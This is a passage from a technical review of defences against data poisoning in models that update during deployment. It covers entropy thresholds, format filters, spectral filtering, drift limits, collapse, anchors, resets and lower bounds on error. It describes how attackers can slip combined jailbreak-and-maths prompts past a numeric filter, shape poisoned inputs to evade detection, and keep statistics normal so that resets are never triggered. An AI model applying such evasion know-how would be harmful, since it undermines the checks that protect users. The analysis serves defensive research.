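| Restoration alone | 51% | 30% |

The threshold removed 38 points of error under the high-entropy attack but only 8 under the low-entropy attack, where the updated model still did slightly worse than the frozen one. Augmentation, which trains the model to give altered copies of each image the same prediction as the original, helped much more against confident errors. Small adversarial changes to an image often lose their effect when the image is altered.

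Averaging keeps a second copy of the model that moves 0.1% of the way towards the current one at each step, and uses its steadier predictions to guide the update. Restoration resets each weight to its original value with 1% probability per step. Restoration helped on its own but added nothing when combined with the other three methods.

With the threshold, augmentation and averaging combined, the error rate under attack was about the same as Tent's without an attack, even though half the stream was adversarial and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. This is the strongest result for any filter-based defence here.

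But Su and colleagues do not report how the combinations performed without an attack, so it is unknown whether they reduce performance in that case. They also tested averaging only on top of augmentation, which left little room for improvement. Koziak and Guo warn that a transformation strong enough to suppress hostile changes can also damage clean images if the service applies it to every image.

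These figures are all average error rates. Nguyen and Nguyen showed in May 2026 that a targeted attack can succeed while the service's overall prediction statistics stay close to normal.

### Rules on content or format

Language models allow a different kind of filter, because an operator often knows what a useful answer should look like. Khattar and colleagues tried a simple version with TTRL. If the majority answer to a prompt was not a number, every rollout for that prompt got a reward of zero, so the prompt did not change the parameters.

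The filter worked against plain jailbreak prompts in the one reported case, which used the smallest Qwen model and prompts from JailbreakV-28k. Without the filter, these prompts had reduced both the model's harmful compliance and its gains in mathematics. The filter prevented both effects, so it protected the model's accuracy but also removed an accidental improvement in safety.

The filter failed for both Qwen models against prompts that combine a harmful request with a maths problem, because the responses contain a number and so pass the check.

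The numeric rule discards no benign prompts from a stream of maths problems, but on a mixed stream it can make contamination worse. Suppose 5% of the prompts are hostile and only 40% of the benign ones have numeric answers, so b = 60%. If the attacker uses combined prompts and all of them pass, the formula gives a hostile share of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4), or about 12%, which is more than double the share before filtering.

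One improvement is to have a separate safety model read each full response and withhold the reward from harmful ones. That should catch many combined prompts, although nobody seems to have tested it with TTRL. But Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model.

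### Spectral filtering

Thresholds and format rules judge each input separately. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why this cannot work in general for high-dimensional data. Suppose each benign point has d independent coordinates with standard deviation 1, so that it typically lies about √d from the mean. An attacker who controls a fraction ε of the points can place them all at that distance in the same direction. This shifts the average by ε√d, even though no hostile point is unusually far from the mean.

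An attacker cannot shift the group's mean without also raising its variance. To shift the mean by δ in some direction, an ε share of the points must lie on average δ/ε away in that direction, which adds about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. For a shift of 0.5 at ε = 5%, the extra variance is about 5, compared with a normal variance of 1. Hostile points scattered in random directions would not raise the variance this way in any one direction, but their effects on the mean would also mostly cancel. The filter therefore only has to find hostile points that push in the same direction.

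The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean of the points and their covariance matrix, from which one can read off the variance in any direction.
2. Find the direction v with the largest variance (the top eigenvector of the matrix).
3. If that variance is close to what benign points would produce, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along v, remove or down-weight the most extreme points, and return to step 1.

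*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced this filter, and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) adapted it for practical use. Earlier methods either lost accuracy as the number of dimensions grew or took too long to compute.

In one of several variants of step 4, the algorithm scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along v, then sets all scores outside the top ε fraction to zero. It removes each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, so it always removes the most extreme point. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) states that each round is more likely to remove outliers than inliers.

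#### A worked example

An example dataset has 20,000 points with 100 coordinates each. The 19,000 benign points follow a standard normal distribution with mean 0. The 1,000 hostile points (5%) have the value 1 in every coordinate, which puts them at distance 10 from the benign mean. A typical benign point is also about 10 away from the mean, and a value of 1 is unremarkable in any single coordinate.

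The variance along the hostile direction is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.7. Among the benign points alone, sampling noise makes the largest variance about 1.15, so a stopping threshold of 1.3 is reasonable. The filter finds the hostile direction and measures how far each point lies along it from the overall mean, which is now 0.5. Every hostile point is 9.5 away, and almost no benign point is more than 5 away. The first round removes all the hostile points, the largest variance falls back to about 1.15, and the algorithm stops.

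| Rule | Distance of the estimate from the benign mean |
|---|---|
| Mean of all points | 0.50 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.66 |
| Mean after dropping the 5% farthest from the overall mean | 0.53 |
| Spectral filter | 0.07 (sampling noise) |

Dropping the farthest points makes things worse, because the farthest 5% are all benign. In the formula, m is 100% and b is about 5%. The median does worse than the plain mean here because it depends only on how many values lie on each side, not on how small the hostile values are.

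A more careful attacker could stay below the threshold. If the hostile points have the usual random scatter but their centre lies 2 away in the chosen direction, the variance there is about 1.2 and the filter stops without removing any points. The estimate is then off by 0.1, so the attacker has given up four fifths of the shift to avoid detection.

#### The guarantee and what it requires

The proof requires the benign data to be stable, meaning that deleting any ε fraction of the benign points leaves a mean within δ of the true mean and a variance within δ²/ε of 1 in every direction. The filter's error is then at most a constant times δ, even under strong contamination.

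For normally distributed data with a known covariance, δ is on the order of ε√log(1/ε), or 0.09 at ε = 5%. If the operator knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the error is on the order of σ√ε, or 0.22σ at the same ε. Neither figure depends on the number of coordinates.

The guarantee also limits false rejections. On average, the filter removes at least as many hostile points as benign ones, and at most εn points are hostile. At ε = 5%, it should therefore remove no more than about 5% of the benign points, however many rounds it runs.

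Some error remains even with unlimited data. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this error can vanish if every hostile point has the same random noise as the benign ones and differs only in its centre. The result is little help against attackers who choose their inputs exactly. The method also needs exponentially many samples in 1/error², so for an error of 0.1 the exponent is of the order of 100.

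#### Cost in a live service

Computing time is manageable because the filter uses only the top direction of the covariance matrix. Standard methods find that direction in about n·d operations per pass without storing the full matrix, which would have 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 parameters. The number of rounds depends on how step 4 works. Gradual down-weighting may take up to εn rounds, while Diakonikolas and Kane report that random removal usually needs only a few on real data.

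The amount of data is the harder problem. The guarantee for normally distributed data requires on the order of d/ε² samples. With d = 50,000 parameters and ε = 5%, that is 20 million gradients, and a batch has perhaps 200. In a batch that small, sampling noise alone would raise the largest variance of benign gradients in any direction from 1 to about 280. An operator could still look for unusual directions by comparing each batch with trusted ones, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

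The filter could instead run on something with fewer dimensions, such as a few hundred features from inside the network, or on inputs pooled from many batches. If it uses the features, an attacker may find inputs that look normal in them but still produce a harmful gradient. Pooling delays the update. Lee and colleagues' encouraging result with a spectral filter came from ordinary training on MNIST, and no one appears to have published a test on test-time updates.

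Stability is also a strong assumption about benign users. The Welsh prompts in the earlier example would produce a variance of 5.7, the same as the hostile points here, so the spectral filter would remove all of them, whereas the median and the trimmed mean kept some of their influence. An operator can avoid this by measuring the normal variance on trusted data that include such requests, but then an attacker can hide hostile points in the same direction.

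### When the attacker knows the filter

Most tests measure m against attacks that were not designed to evade the filter, but a real attacker may try to evade it. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a more demanding test of a filter that screens training data for models that link images and text. The attackers knew how the filter detected poisoned examples and changed those examples to avoid detection.

Making the images look more normal to evade the filter weakened two of the three attacks so much that they succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a filter. The third attack became harder to detect and lost none of its strength. In some of those runs, filtering raised the attack's average success rate, although the results varied widely between training runs. A filter is most useful when the feature it detects is also the one that makes the attack work, as with the variance in spectral filtering.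 Attacks don't depend on entropy or answer format in this way, so an attacker can change them without weakening the attack much.

An operator using the formula can get a fair estimate of the error rate b by checking a sample of rejected inputs by hand, if most of the traffic is benign. The error rate m is known only for attacks that someone has already tried, so it is safer to plan for a much higher value.

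## Repeated updates: when small shifts stop and when they add up

Some hostile inputs get past any filter, and when updates persist, each update starts from a model that earlier hostile inputs have changed. Over thousands of updates, the shifts may level off or grow until the model fails. The outcome depends mostly on the benign inputs. The shift has a limit if they pull the model back towards correct behaviour, but if the update takes its labels from the model itself, they can reinforce an error that hostile inputs started.

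### A detector that follows its own inputs

The clearest case of a limit on repeated shifts comes from network security. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a detector that keeps the average of past inputs, called the centre, and raises an alarm when a new input falls outside a radius r around it. The detector updates the centre using only inputs within that radius. The attacker has an exploit outside the radius and wants to move the centre towards it until the detector accepts the exploit.

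The attacker knows where the centre is and can add inputs, but can't change anyone else's. The best hostile input lies at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit. The detector accepts it and moves the centre slightly. The accepted region moves too, so the next hostile input can lie a little farther out.

How quickly this works depends on the detector's memory. Suppose the detector has learned from n benign inputs and everything after that is hostile. If it remembers all its inputs, the k-th hostile one moves the centre by 1/(n + k) of a radius. After i hostile inputs, the shift in radii is

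1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

A shift of one radius therefore takes at least 1.7n hostile inputs, and a shift of five radii takes 147n. But a detector with such a long memory reacts less and less to genuine changes in the traffic.

With a fixed window of n inputs, every new input has weight 1/n. After i hostile inputs the shift is i/n radii, so a shift of five radii takes 5n hostile inputs. This holds when each new input replaces a copy of the centre, and on average when it replaces a random old input. When each new input replaced the most similar old input in simulations, the shift still grew linearly, and in high dimensions it grew faster than under the simpler rule.

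### How benign inputs limit the shift

Now suppose that the attacker controls only a share ε of the stream. Measure distances in radii, put the benign mean at 0, and let D be the expected position of the centre in the attacker's direction. With a fixed window, the update is

new centre = old centre + (input − old centre)/n.

A hostile input lies one radius beyond the centre, so it adds 1/n to D. A benign input lies at 0 on average, so it changes D by −D/n. Weighting the two by their shares gives

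D_{i+1} = D_i + ε/n − (1 − ε)D_i/n.

The hostile push stays constant while the benign pull grows with D. They cancel when (1 − ε)D = ε, so the limit is D = ε/(1 − ε). Starting from zero, the full solution is

D_i = ε/(1 − ε) × [1 − (1 − (1 − ε)/n)^i],

which approaches the limit without ever exceeding it. At ε = 5% of the stream, the limit is 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 radii, and at 50% it is 1.

With n = 1,000 and ε = 5%, the centre gets halfway to its limit after about 730 inputs and then slows down. The 5,000 hostile inputs in a stream of 100,000 could move the centre by five radii on their own, but the benign inputs keep the expected shift to about a twentieth of a radius.

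### When the detector rejects benign inputs

This calculation assumes that the detector learns from every benign input, wherever the centre has moved. In reality, as the centre shifts, some benign inputs on the side it is moving away from fall outside the radius. The detector then ignores these inputs, which would have pulled the centre back the most.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector's false-alarm rate, the share of benign inputs that it rejects, exceeds a limit α, it stops learning and reloads a safe earlier state. The expected shift then satisfies

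D ≤ (ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α)).

The factor 1 − α appears because false alarms leave fewer benign inputs to pull the centre back. The term α(1 − ε) appears because the rejected benign inputs tend to lie on the side away from the attacker, so the remaining ones are, on average, slightly closer to the exploit. At ε = 5%, the bound is 0.053 with no false alarms, 0.058 with α = 0.5% and 0.17 with α = 10%.

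An operator needs trusted benign inputs to tell how many alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new inputs for perhaps a day and estimating the false alarm rate before the detector learns from them. Their proof also assumes that benign inputs scatter symmetrically around a fixed mean, which is rarely true during test-time updates.

### Critical shares in real network traffic

A test of the theory used 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The detector held 250 inputs, and an attacker who controlled all new inputs needed to replace at most 35% of those 250 to get an exploit accepted.

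The share of mixed traffic an attacker would need depends on how far the exploit lies outside the accepted region. For the 20 exploits, this distance, D, ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. Solving D = ε/(1 − ε) for the attacker's share, ε, gives D/(1 + D), so the critical share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% of traffic. It was at least 13% for 15 of the exploits. In simulation, an attack using the exploit that required 15.2% failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

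The formula was accurate, but a limited shift can still be harmful. A shift of only 0.058 radii was enough for the easiest exploit.

### Updates that reinforce themselves

Benign inputs protect this detector because their mean doesn't depend on where the centre is. Entropy minimisation, pseudo-labelling and majority-vote rewards lack that protection because their training signal on a benign input comes from the current model. If that model is wrong more often than right, the updates reinforce its errors.

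A toy model illustrates the difference, although it is far too simple to predict what a real system will do. Let p be the probability that the model shows the right behaviour on some kind of benign input, and suppose there is only one wrong alternative. Then let

dp/dt be proportional to p(1 − p)[(1 − ε)(2p − 1) − ε].

The factor p(1 − p) makes change slow when the model is nearly certain of either behaviour. In the brackets, benign inputs push towards the more common behaviour with a strength equal to its lead, 2p − 1, while hostile inputs always push towards the wrong behaviour with strength 1.

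The model recovers only if the bracketed term is positive, which requires p to start above 1/(2(1 − ε)). Equivalently, the hostile share ε must be below 1 − 1/(2p), the same threshold as for hostile votes added to a majority vote. This limit is 44% at p = 0.9, 17% at p = 0.6, and zero at p = 0.5.

In the detector, a slightly larger ε causes a slightly larger shift, but here it can reverse the outcome. Starting from p = 0.6, the model recovers completely at ε = 10% and fails completely at ε = 20%. Once p falls below one half, the benign inputs alone push it down further, so the damage is permanent even if the attack stops.

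Average accuracy can also overstate how much contamination a model tolerates on its weaker tasks. If a model is right 95% of the time on half of its tasks and 55% on the rest, it tolerates a hostile share of only 9% on the weaker half, although its 75% average would imply 33%.

The form of the equation has some support from *Rate or Fate?*, in which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. Their key quantity, J, is the share of right answers that earn a reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. In their equation, the model improves if J is positive and deteriorates if J is negative, while the size of J affects only the speed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial reward errors and found the same turning point at J = 0.

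With self-made rewards, J depends on the model. If each rollout earned a reward for matching another randomly chosen rollout, J would be p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is the benign term in the toy model. Rad and colleagues' equation multiplies J by a different factor, but that factor is always positive, so it changes the speed but not the threshold.

### Where the toy model fails

The toy model in effect pools all inputs into one vote, with a share ε of the votes coming from hostile inputs. In TTRL, each prompt has its own vote. With many rollouts, the vote on a benign prompt is almost always right once p is clearly above one half. Benign prompts then counteract hostile ones at nearly full strength, and by the same equation the tolerable share would be close to 50%. When the model is almost certain, however, most benign votes are unanimous and produce no gradient, while a hostile prompt with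 a split vote still produces one.

Hostile inputs may also have little effect on the benign behaviour, or even improve it. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, for example, jailbreak prompts often made models refuse a larger share of harmful requests.

The equation also leaves out randomness, which matters when two answers are nearly tied. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026, *The Race Is Decided Early!*) trained three language models on multiple-choice questions with majority-vote rewards and derived a formula for the chance that the second-place answer eventually wins. In one simulated example with eight votes per step, the second-place answer won 30% of the time. The winning answer was usually settled early in training. When they kept training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached a probability of 95%, no other answer overtook it.

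So a share of hostile inputs below the toy model's threshold could still change which answer wins when the candidates are nearly tied, and a share above it could fail to. Hostile inputs should matter much more if they arrive before the model has settled on an answer.

Questions also influence each other through shared parameters. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when the questions did not share parameters. None of these questions was hostile. An attacker's prompts would act through the same parameters, presumably with more effect, since the attacker could choose prompts that influence other answers. The experiments used single-letter answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model, so the percentages may not carry over to long reasoning tasks.

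### Collapse without an attacker

The same feedback can degrade a model that receives only benign inputs. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual maths problems during TTRL. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of the problems went from solvable to less accurately answered, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Accuracy on a problem rarely recovered after it fell.

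Average accuracy can hide these losses. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's overall score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though its accuracy fell on 54% of the problems. Many of those losses were probably small.

On the problems this model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer initially won about 58% of the votes taken, but by the last third of training it almost never won. With ε = 0, the toy model predicts recovery wherever the correct answer starts with a majority. Chance and interference from other problems probably explain the difference, so ordinary errors can act like a hostile share even without an attacker.

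Lin and colleagues propose a defence that tracks how often each problem's majority answer changes. It reduces the reward while the answer is unstable and often skips updates on problems that were once contested but have since settled. For the same Llama model, it cut the share of problems that lost accuracy from 60.2% to 28.0%. It also gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, which helps a correct answer survive but would help an attacker's answer just as much.

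He et al. found that all the self-generated rewards they tested raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. The model's initial knowledge, rather than tuning, determined when the decline began. Training on small sets of problems avoided the decline, but a service that learns from an endless stream of new prompts cannot rely on that protection.

An earlier paper, *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020), considered a classifier that labels slowly changing data and then retrains on its own labels. In one constructed case, the loss, measured from 0 to 1, can double every two rounds even with unlimited data. Starting from 0.01, it would reach 0.5 within 14 rounds. Limiting the size of the weights helped in practice. Without such a limit, accuracy on gradually rotating digits dropped from 88% to 46%.

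#### A theorem about two classes

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, define collapse as the point from which a model no longer predicts some classes that still occur in the data. They analyse a simple classifier with two classes, 0 and 1, whose true means are a distance L apart. The classifier assigns its own label to each input, then moves its estimate of that class's mean slightly towards the input.

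Let d be the distance from the classifier's estimate for class 0 to the true mean of class 1. Let e be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. Their theorem states that one update changes d by at most

a × p₀ × (L − d/(1 − e)),

where a is the update rate and p₀ is the true share of class 0. The estimate therefore moves towards the wrong class whenever e exceeds 1 − d/L. At the start d equals L, so any such error is enough.

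If e stays constant, the drift stops at d = (1 − e)L, much as the detector's centre stops at its limit. Collapse requires e to keep rising, which the drift can cause because a misplaced estimate produces more wrong labels.

In a simulation, Hoang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels on inputs that the classifier had correctly assigned to class 1, which at the start was only about 4% of all labels. The classifier remained accurate without the flips, but with them it eventually assigned every input to class 0.

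#### The same images twenty times

They then tested real image models on the same sequence of corrupted images 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together. The table gives the error rates. RoTTA and TRIBE are adaptation methods designed for changing streams, and PeTTA is the researchers' own method.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, first pass | CIFAR-10-C, 20th pass | ImageNet-C, first pass | ImageNet-C, 20th pass |
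|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 18.0% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| Full reset at fixed intervals | 31.1% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.2% |

A short trial would have missed the late failures of both RoTTA and TRIBE. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA was worse than the frozen model from the seventh pass onwards. On ImageNet-C, TRIBE still beat the frozen model on the tenth pass, but its error rate was 96.5% on the twelfth.

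The order of benign inputs mattered a great deal. In tests by Su and colleagues, CoTTA and ROID had error rates below 20% on CIFAR-10-C even when half the stream was hostile. Here, with no attacker but with similar images arriving together, their first-pass error rates were 82% and 73%. A method that withstands one kind of attack can therefore still fail on benign inputs that arrive in an unfavorable order.

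### Whether benign inputs repair the damage

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the first experiments on deliberate attacks of this kind. The attacker cannot see the target model's parameters or predictions and prepares hostile images in advance, using a separate model if necessary. Ten hostile images reduced one model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%.

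That model used DUA, which updates the model's normalisation statistics after each image. The paper's introduction names a different method, but the detailed results suggest it was DUA. The attack needed only random noise added to ordinary images. DUA gives early images the most weight, and under the paper's settings the first ten make up about 55% of the statistics. This weighting probably explains much of the damage.

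Mixing hostile and benign inputs weakened the attacks. With TTT, which trains the model to predict how far an image has been rotated, accuracy on clean images fell from 93.4% to 88.5% over 100 inputs when half were hostile. With Tent, making 20% of the inputs hostile lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on clean images and 11.6 on low-contrast ones.

Benign inputs gave little protection when they arrived before the attack, but helped much more when they arrived after it. For TTT on blurred images, 5,000 benign images raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and then 100 hostile images lowered it by 22.6 points. With DUA, 500 benign images brought accuracy back to about 66%, whether 50 or 500 hostile images had come first. When 500 benign images came before 500 hostile ones, accuracy ended at 44%.

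DUA's recovery makes sense because its statistics come from the inputs, not from the model's own predictions. Still, anyone who used the service before it recovered got worse predictions. Cong and colleagues report broadly similar recovery for the other three methods, including Tent, which learns from its own predictions. The damage to Tent was milder, so the model may have stayed accurate enough for benign inputs to restore it.

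### Anchors, slow averaging and resets

A single formula describes the common defences reasonably well while the shift is small. Let x be the model's displacement in the direction the attacker wants. Hostile inputs push with an average force of at most εG, where G is the cap on one input's pull. Benign inputs pull back with force (1 − ε)hx, where h is their restoring strength. An anchor adds a pull of λx towards the original model. The forces balance at

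displacement = εG / ((1 − ε)h + λ).

With G = 1, h = 1 and λ = 0, this is the detector's limit, ε/(1 − ε). In a self-reinforcing update, h can be negative, so benign inputs push the model farther away. The shift then has a limit only if λ > (1 − ε)|h|.

The table uses G = 1 and ε = 5% of the stream. The last column gives h/(h + λ), the fraction of a real change in the benign inputs that the model follows when there is no attacker.

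| Anchor strength λ | Displacement, h = 1 | Displacement, h = −0.5 | Adaptation kept, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | no limit | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.042 | no limit | 80% |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.095 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 20% |

When benign inputs already pull the model back, an anchor can add more error than it removes, as can mixing in training-time statistics. If the correct setting moves by 0.5, an anchor with λ = 1 prevents 0.027 of the displacement from hostile inputs but leaves the model 0.25 short of the new setting. When h is negative, some anchor is necessary.

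#### Anchors

The anchor can penalize changes to the parameters, penalize changes to the predictions, or randomly restore weights. For example, restoring each weight with 1% probability per step removes, on average, 1% of the displacement per step.

The choice of what to anchor seems to matter as much as the anchor's strength. In the repeated-image tests of Hoang and colleagues, a fixed penalty on parameter changes barely helped. The average error on CIFAR-10-C was 42.6% without an anchor and 42.0–43.3% with this penalty. Penalizing changes to the predicted probabilities instead lowered the error to 25.4%, perhaps because this limits changes in the model's behaviour directly.

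PeTTA combines both penalties with a measure of drift, which is how far the internal features of each predicted class have moved from their original values. As drift grows, PeTTA strengthens the parameter anchor and slows the updates. This lowered the average error to 22.8%.

PeTTA adapts less freely than EATA, which made it less accurate at first. On the first pass through ImageNet-C, PeTTA's error rate was 65.3%, compared with 60.4% for EATA. But by the 20th pass, EATA's error rate was 99%. In a longer test of 80,000 batches, PeTTA's average error rate was 64%, compared with 83% for the frozen model. An attacker could cause drift to make PeTTA stop adapting, though that would usually do less harm than a collapse.

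#### Slow averaging

Averaging the model's parameters over time slows the shift from adversarial inputs and the correction from benign inputs equally, so it doesn't change the displacement at which they balance. At the 0.1% rate that Su and colleagues tested, the average takes about 700 steps to cover half the distance to the current model. Like a running average of batch statistics, it weakens a short attack but only delays the effect of a small, steady one, which a rule without memory can easily fail to distinguish from noise. It also delays adaptation to real changes by the same amount.

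#### Resets

A reset returns the model to its original parameters, removing all accumulated displacement. It works even when h is negative, provided it happens before the damage becomes serious. But it also erases what the model has learned from benign inputs. On ImageNet-C, full resets at fixed intervals gave an average error of 72.8%, compared with 60.5% for PeTTA and 82% for the frozen model, so the resets reduced error by less than half as much as PeTTA did.

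Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model only when collapse seems near. Their method measures how strongly predictions concentrate on a few classes and resets when that concentration exceeds its long-run average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, which wrong labels tend to damage first, and resets more layers when the concentration is higher. A separate penalty helps the model recover useful parameters from before the reset. On the hardest version of a long benchmark with gradually changing corruption, they report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method.

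Their tests did not include an attacker, and the trigger has two weaknesses. Nguyen and Nguyen showed that a targeted attack can keep class frequencies close to normal, which would let it avoid a reset. An attacker could also send many images of one class to trigger unnecessary resets, repeatedly erasing useful adaptation.

An operator choosing between these defences could estimate h by copying the model, shifting the copy slightly towards a known kind of error, and running both versions on the same recent traffic with updates on. If the copy returns to the original's behaviour, h is positive on that traffic. If the two move farther apart, h is negative, and the service needs an anchor or resets even without an attack.

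## Limits that no defence can beat

Anchors, filters and robust aggregators all leave some error. Better designs can reduce this error, but no design can eliminate it, because an attacker can contaminate the streams from two different groups of benign users so that they become identical. This holds however much data and computing power the operator has.

### Two benign populations, one stream

Suppose a service receives 1,000 pictures, 500 of cats and 500 of dogs, and the operator knows that 50 of them are hostile (ε = 5%). If the attacker sent 50 cats, the benign pictures were 450 cats and 500 dogs, so cats made up 47.4% of them. If the attacker sent 50 dogs, cats made up 52.6%. The operator sees the same stream in both cases, so any estimate of the benign share of cats is off by at least 2.6 percentage points in at least one case. Collecting a million pictures doesn't reduce this error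 if the attacker still sends 5% of them.

The general version uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the example, it is 52.6% − 47.4%, or about 0.053, which equals 0.05/0.95. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever two benign distributions P₁ and P₂ have a TV of ε/(1 − ε), an attacker in Huber's model can make them indistinguishable.

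1. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities that P₁ and P₂ give to an input x. If the benign inputs come from P₁, the attacker sends only inputs that are more common under P₂, with probability max(p₂(x) − p₁(x), 0)/TV. Dividing by TV makes these probabilities add up to 1.
2. The hostile part of the stream is ε times that. Because TV = ε/(1 − ε), it equals (1 − ε) × max(p₂(x) − p₁(x), 0).
3. Adding the benign part, (1 − ε)p₁(x), gives (1 − ε) × max(p₁(x), p₂(x)) for the whole stream.
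4. If the benign inputs come from P₂ instead, the attacker swaps the roles of p₁ and p₂. The total is the same, because the larger of two numbers does not depend on their order.

Any method must then behave the same way in both cases. If the right answers are a distance D apart, its average error is at least D/2 in at least one case.

### How large the unavoidable error is

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means δ apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

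(1 − ε)Φ(δ/2) = 1/2,

which is the equation for the median's worst-case bias. At ε = 5% the two means are 0.132 apart, so no method can guarantee an error below 0.066. The median achieves exactly that in a large sample, so in one dimension there is nothing left to gain.

The attack that forces this error is hard to spot. About 99% of the hostile values lie within three standard deviations of the benign mean, and they are most common a little over one standard deviation away. Filtering the stream cannot help, because the limit applies to any method that sees only the stream.

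The result is worse if benign values need not be normal and the operator knows only that their standard deviation is at most 1. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 values are 0, 50 are 4.48 and 50 are −4.48. Either group of 50 could be hostile, because the other 950 values have a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The benign mean is 0.236 if the negative values are hostile and −0.236 if the positive values are. The best single estimate of the benign mean is 0, which is off by 0.236 either way.

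In general, this construction gives an error of √(ε/(1 − 2ε)), and no aggregator can have a robustness coefficient below the square of that error, ε/(1 − 2ε). Karimireddy and colleagues use a similar example, with rare but genuine large values, to prove that the error must grow like √ε.

The table gives the errors that no method can avoid, measured in standard deviations of the benign values. The middle column assumes an attacker who can replace benign inputs as well as add hostile ones (strong contamination). The condition for identical streams is then TV = 2ε, which nearly doubles the error when ε is small.

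| Hostile share | Normal values, attacker adds | Normal values, attacker replaces | Only the standard deviation is known, attacker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.41 |

For small ε, the error with normally distributed values is about 1.25ε, so reducing contamination from 1% to 0.01% cuts the error a hundredfold. The same reduction cuts the error in the last column only tenfold. That column is probably the better guide to gradients from language models, where a few unusual prompts can produce very large values.

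More data reduces sampling noise but not these errors. For normal data with d coordinates and n inputs, Chen and colleagues show that the best possible error is of the order of √(d/n) or the contaminated fraction ε, whichever is larger. With 100 coordinates and 10,000 inputs, √(d/n) is 0.1, so contamination well below 10% hardly changes the total error. With a million inputs, √(d/n) is 0.01, so contamination of a few per cent dominates.

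Some properties of the inputs are harder to protect than the mean. Chen and colleagues also consider the direction in which normal data vary most. If the variance in that direction exceeds the variance elsewhere by λ, the unavoidable error is of the order of ε/λ. The error grows as λ shrinks because an attacker needs few inputs to hide or imitate a faint pattern. At ε = 5% and λ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.5, so the estimated direction may be badly wrong.

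### What carries over to a neural network

The core of the argument applies unchanged to neural networks. Updating on either of two identical streams gives the same result, whatever the network's architecture or training signal.

The numbers in the table describe the mean of some quantity, such as one coordinate of the gradient, and nobody knows in general how much a shift of 0.066 in a gradient changes a model's answers. Not knowing which benign population is the real one does no harm if the ideal models for both give the same answers. The argument also assumes that the attacker knows both distributions and can produce any input, including inputs with exactly the right gradients. A real attacker may manage only a rough imitation, leaving differences that the defender could detect.

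Updates that rely on the model's own labels can have unavoidable error even with no contamination (ε = 0). Two populations may send identical inputs that call for different answers, so no one can detect a wrong population majority without outside information.

### Why half is the ceiling

At ε = 50%, ε/(1 − ε) equals 1, the largest value a total variation distance can take. The attacker can then make any two benign distributions produce the same stream. Karimireddy and colleagues give the simplest example, in which half the inputs have the value a and the other half the value b. The operator cannot tell which half is benign, even knowing that all benign inputs are identical.

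If a defender knew that benign inputs were all similar, and less than half of the stream was contaminated, it could identify the benign inputs because they would form the larger group. The unavoidable error therefore depends on how much benign inputs vary as well as on the contaminated fraction ε. A service whose users all want much the same thing can in principle tolerate far more contamination than one whose users make widely varied requests.

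The ceiling applies when the method must give one answer. A method that is allowed to return a short list can do better, since in the example the list "a or b" is certain to contain the right value. But a deployed model has only one set of parameters at a time, so the operator would still need a way to choose from the list.

### Limits that apply only to fast algorithms

Some published error rates are higher than the unavoidable error because the method has to run in a reasonable time. A better algorithm can remove this excess error, so it isn't a fundamental limit.

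Chen and colleagues reach the best possible rate for estimating a covariance matrix, but their method must check the data in every direction. Their software handles only about ten dimensions, and in 2017 they called it an open question whether any fast algorithm could match that rate. *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (Wang and Tan, 2021) lists a later method, based on convex optimisation, whose error is of order ε when there are enough data.

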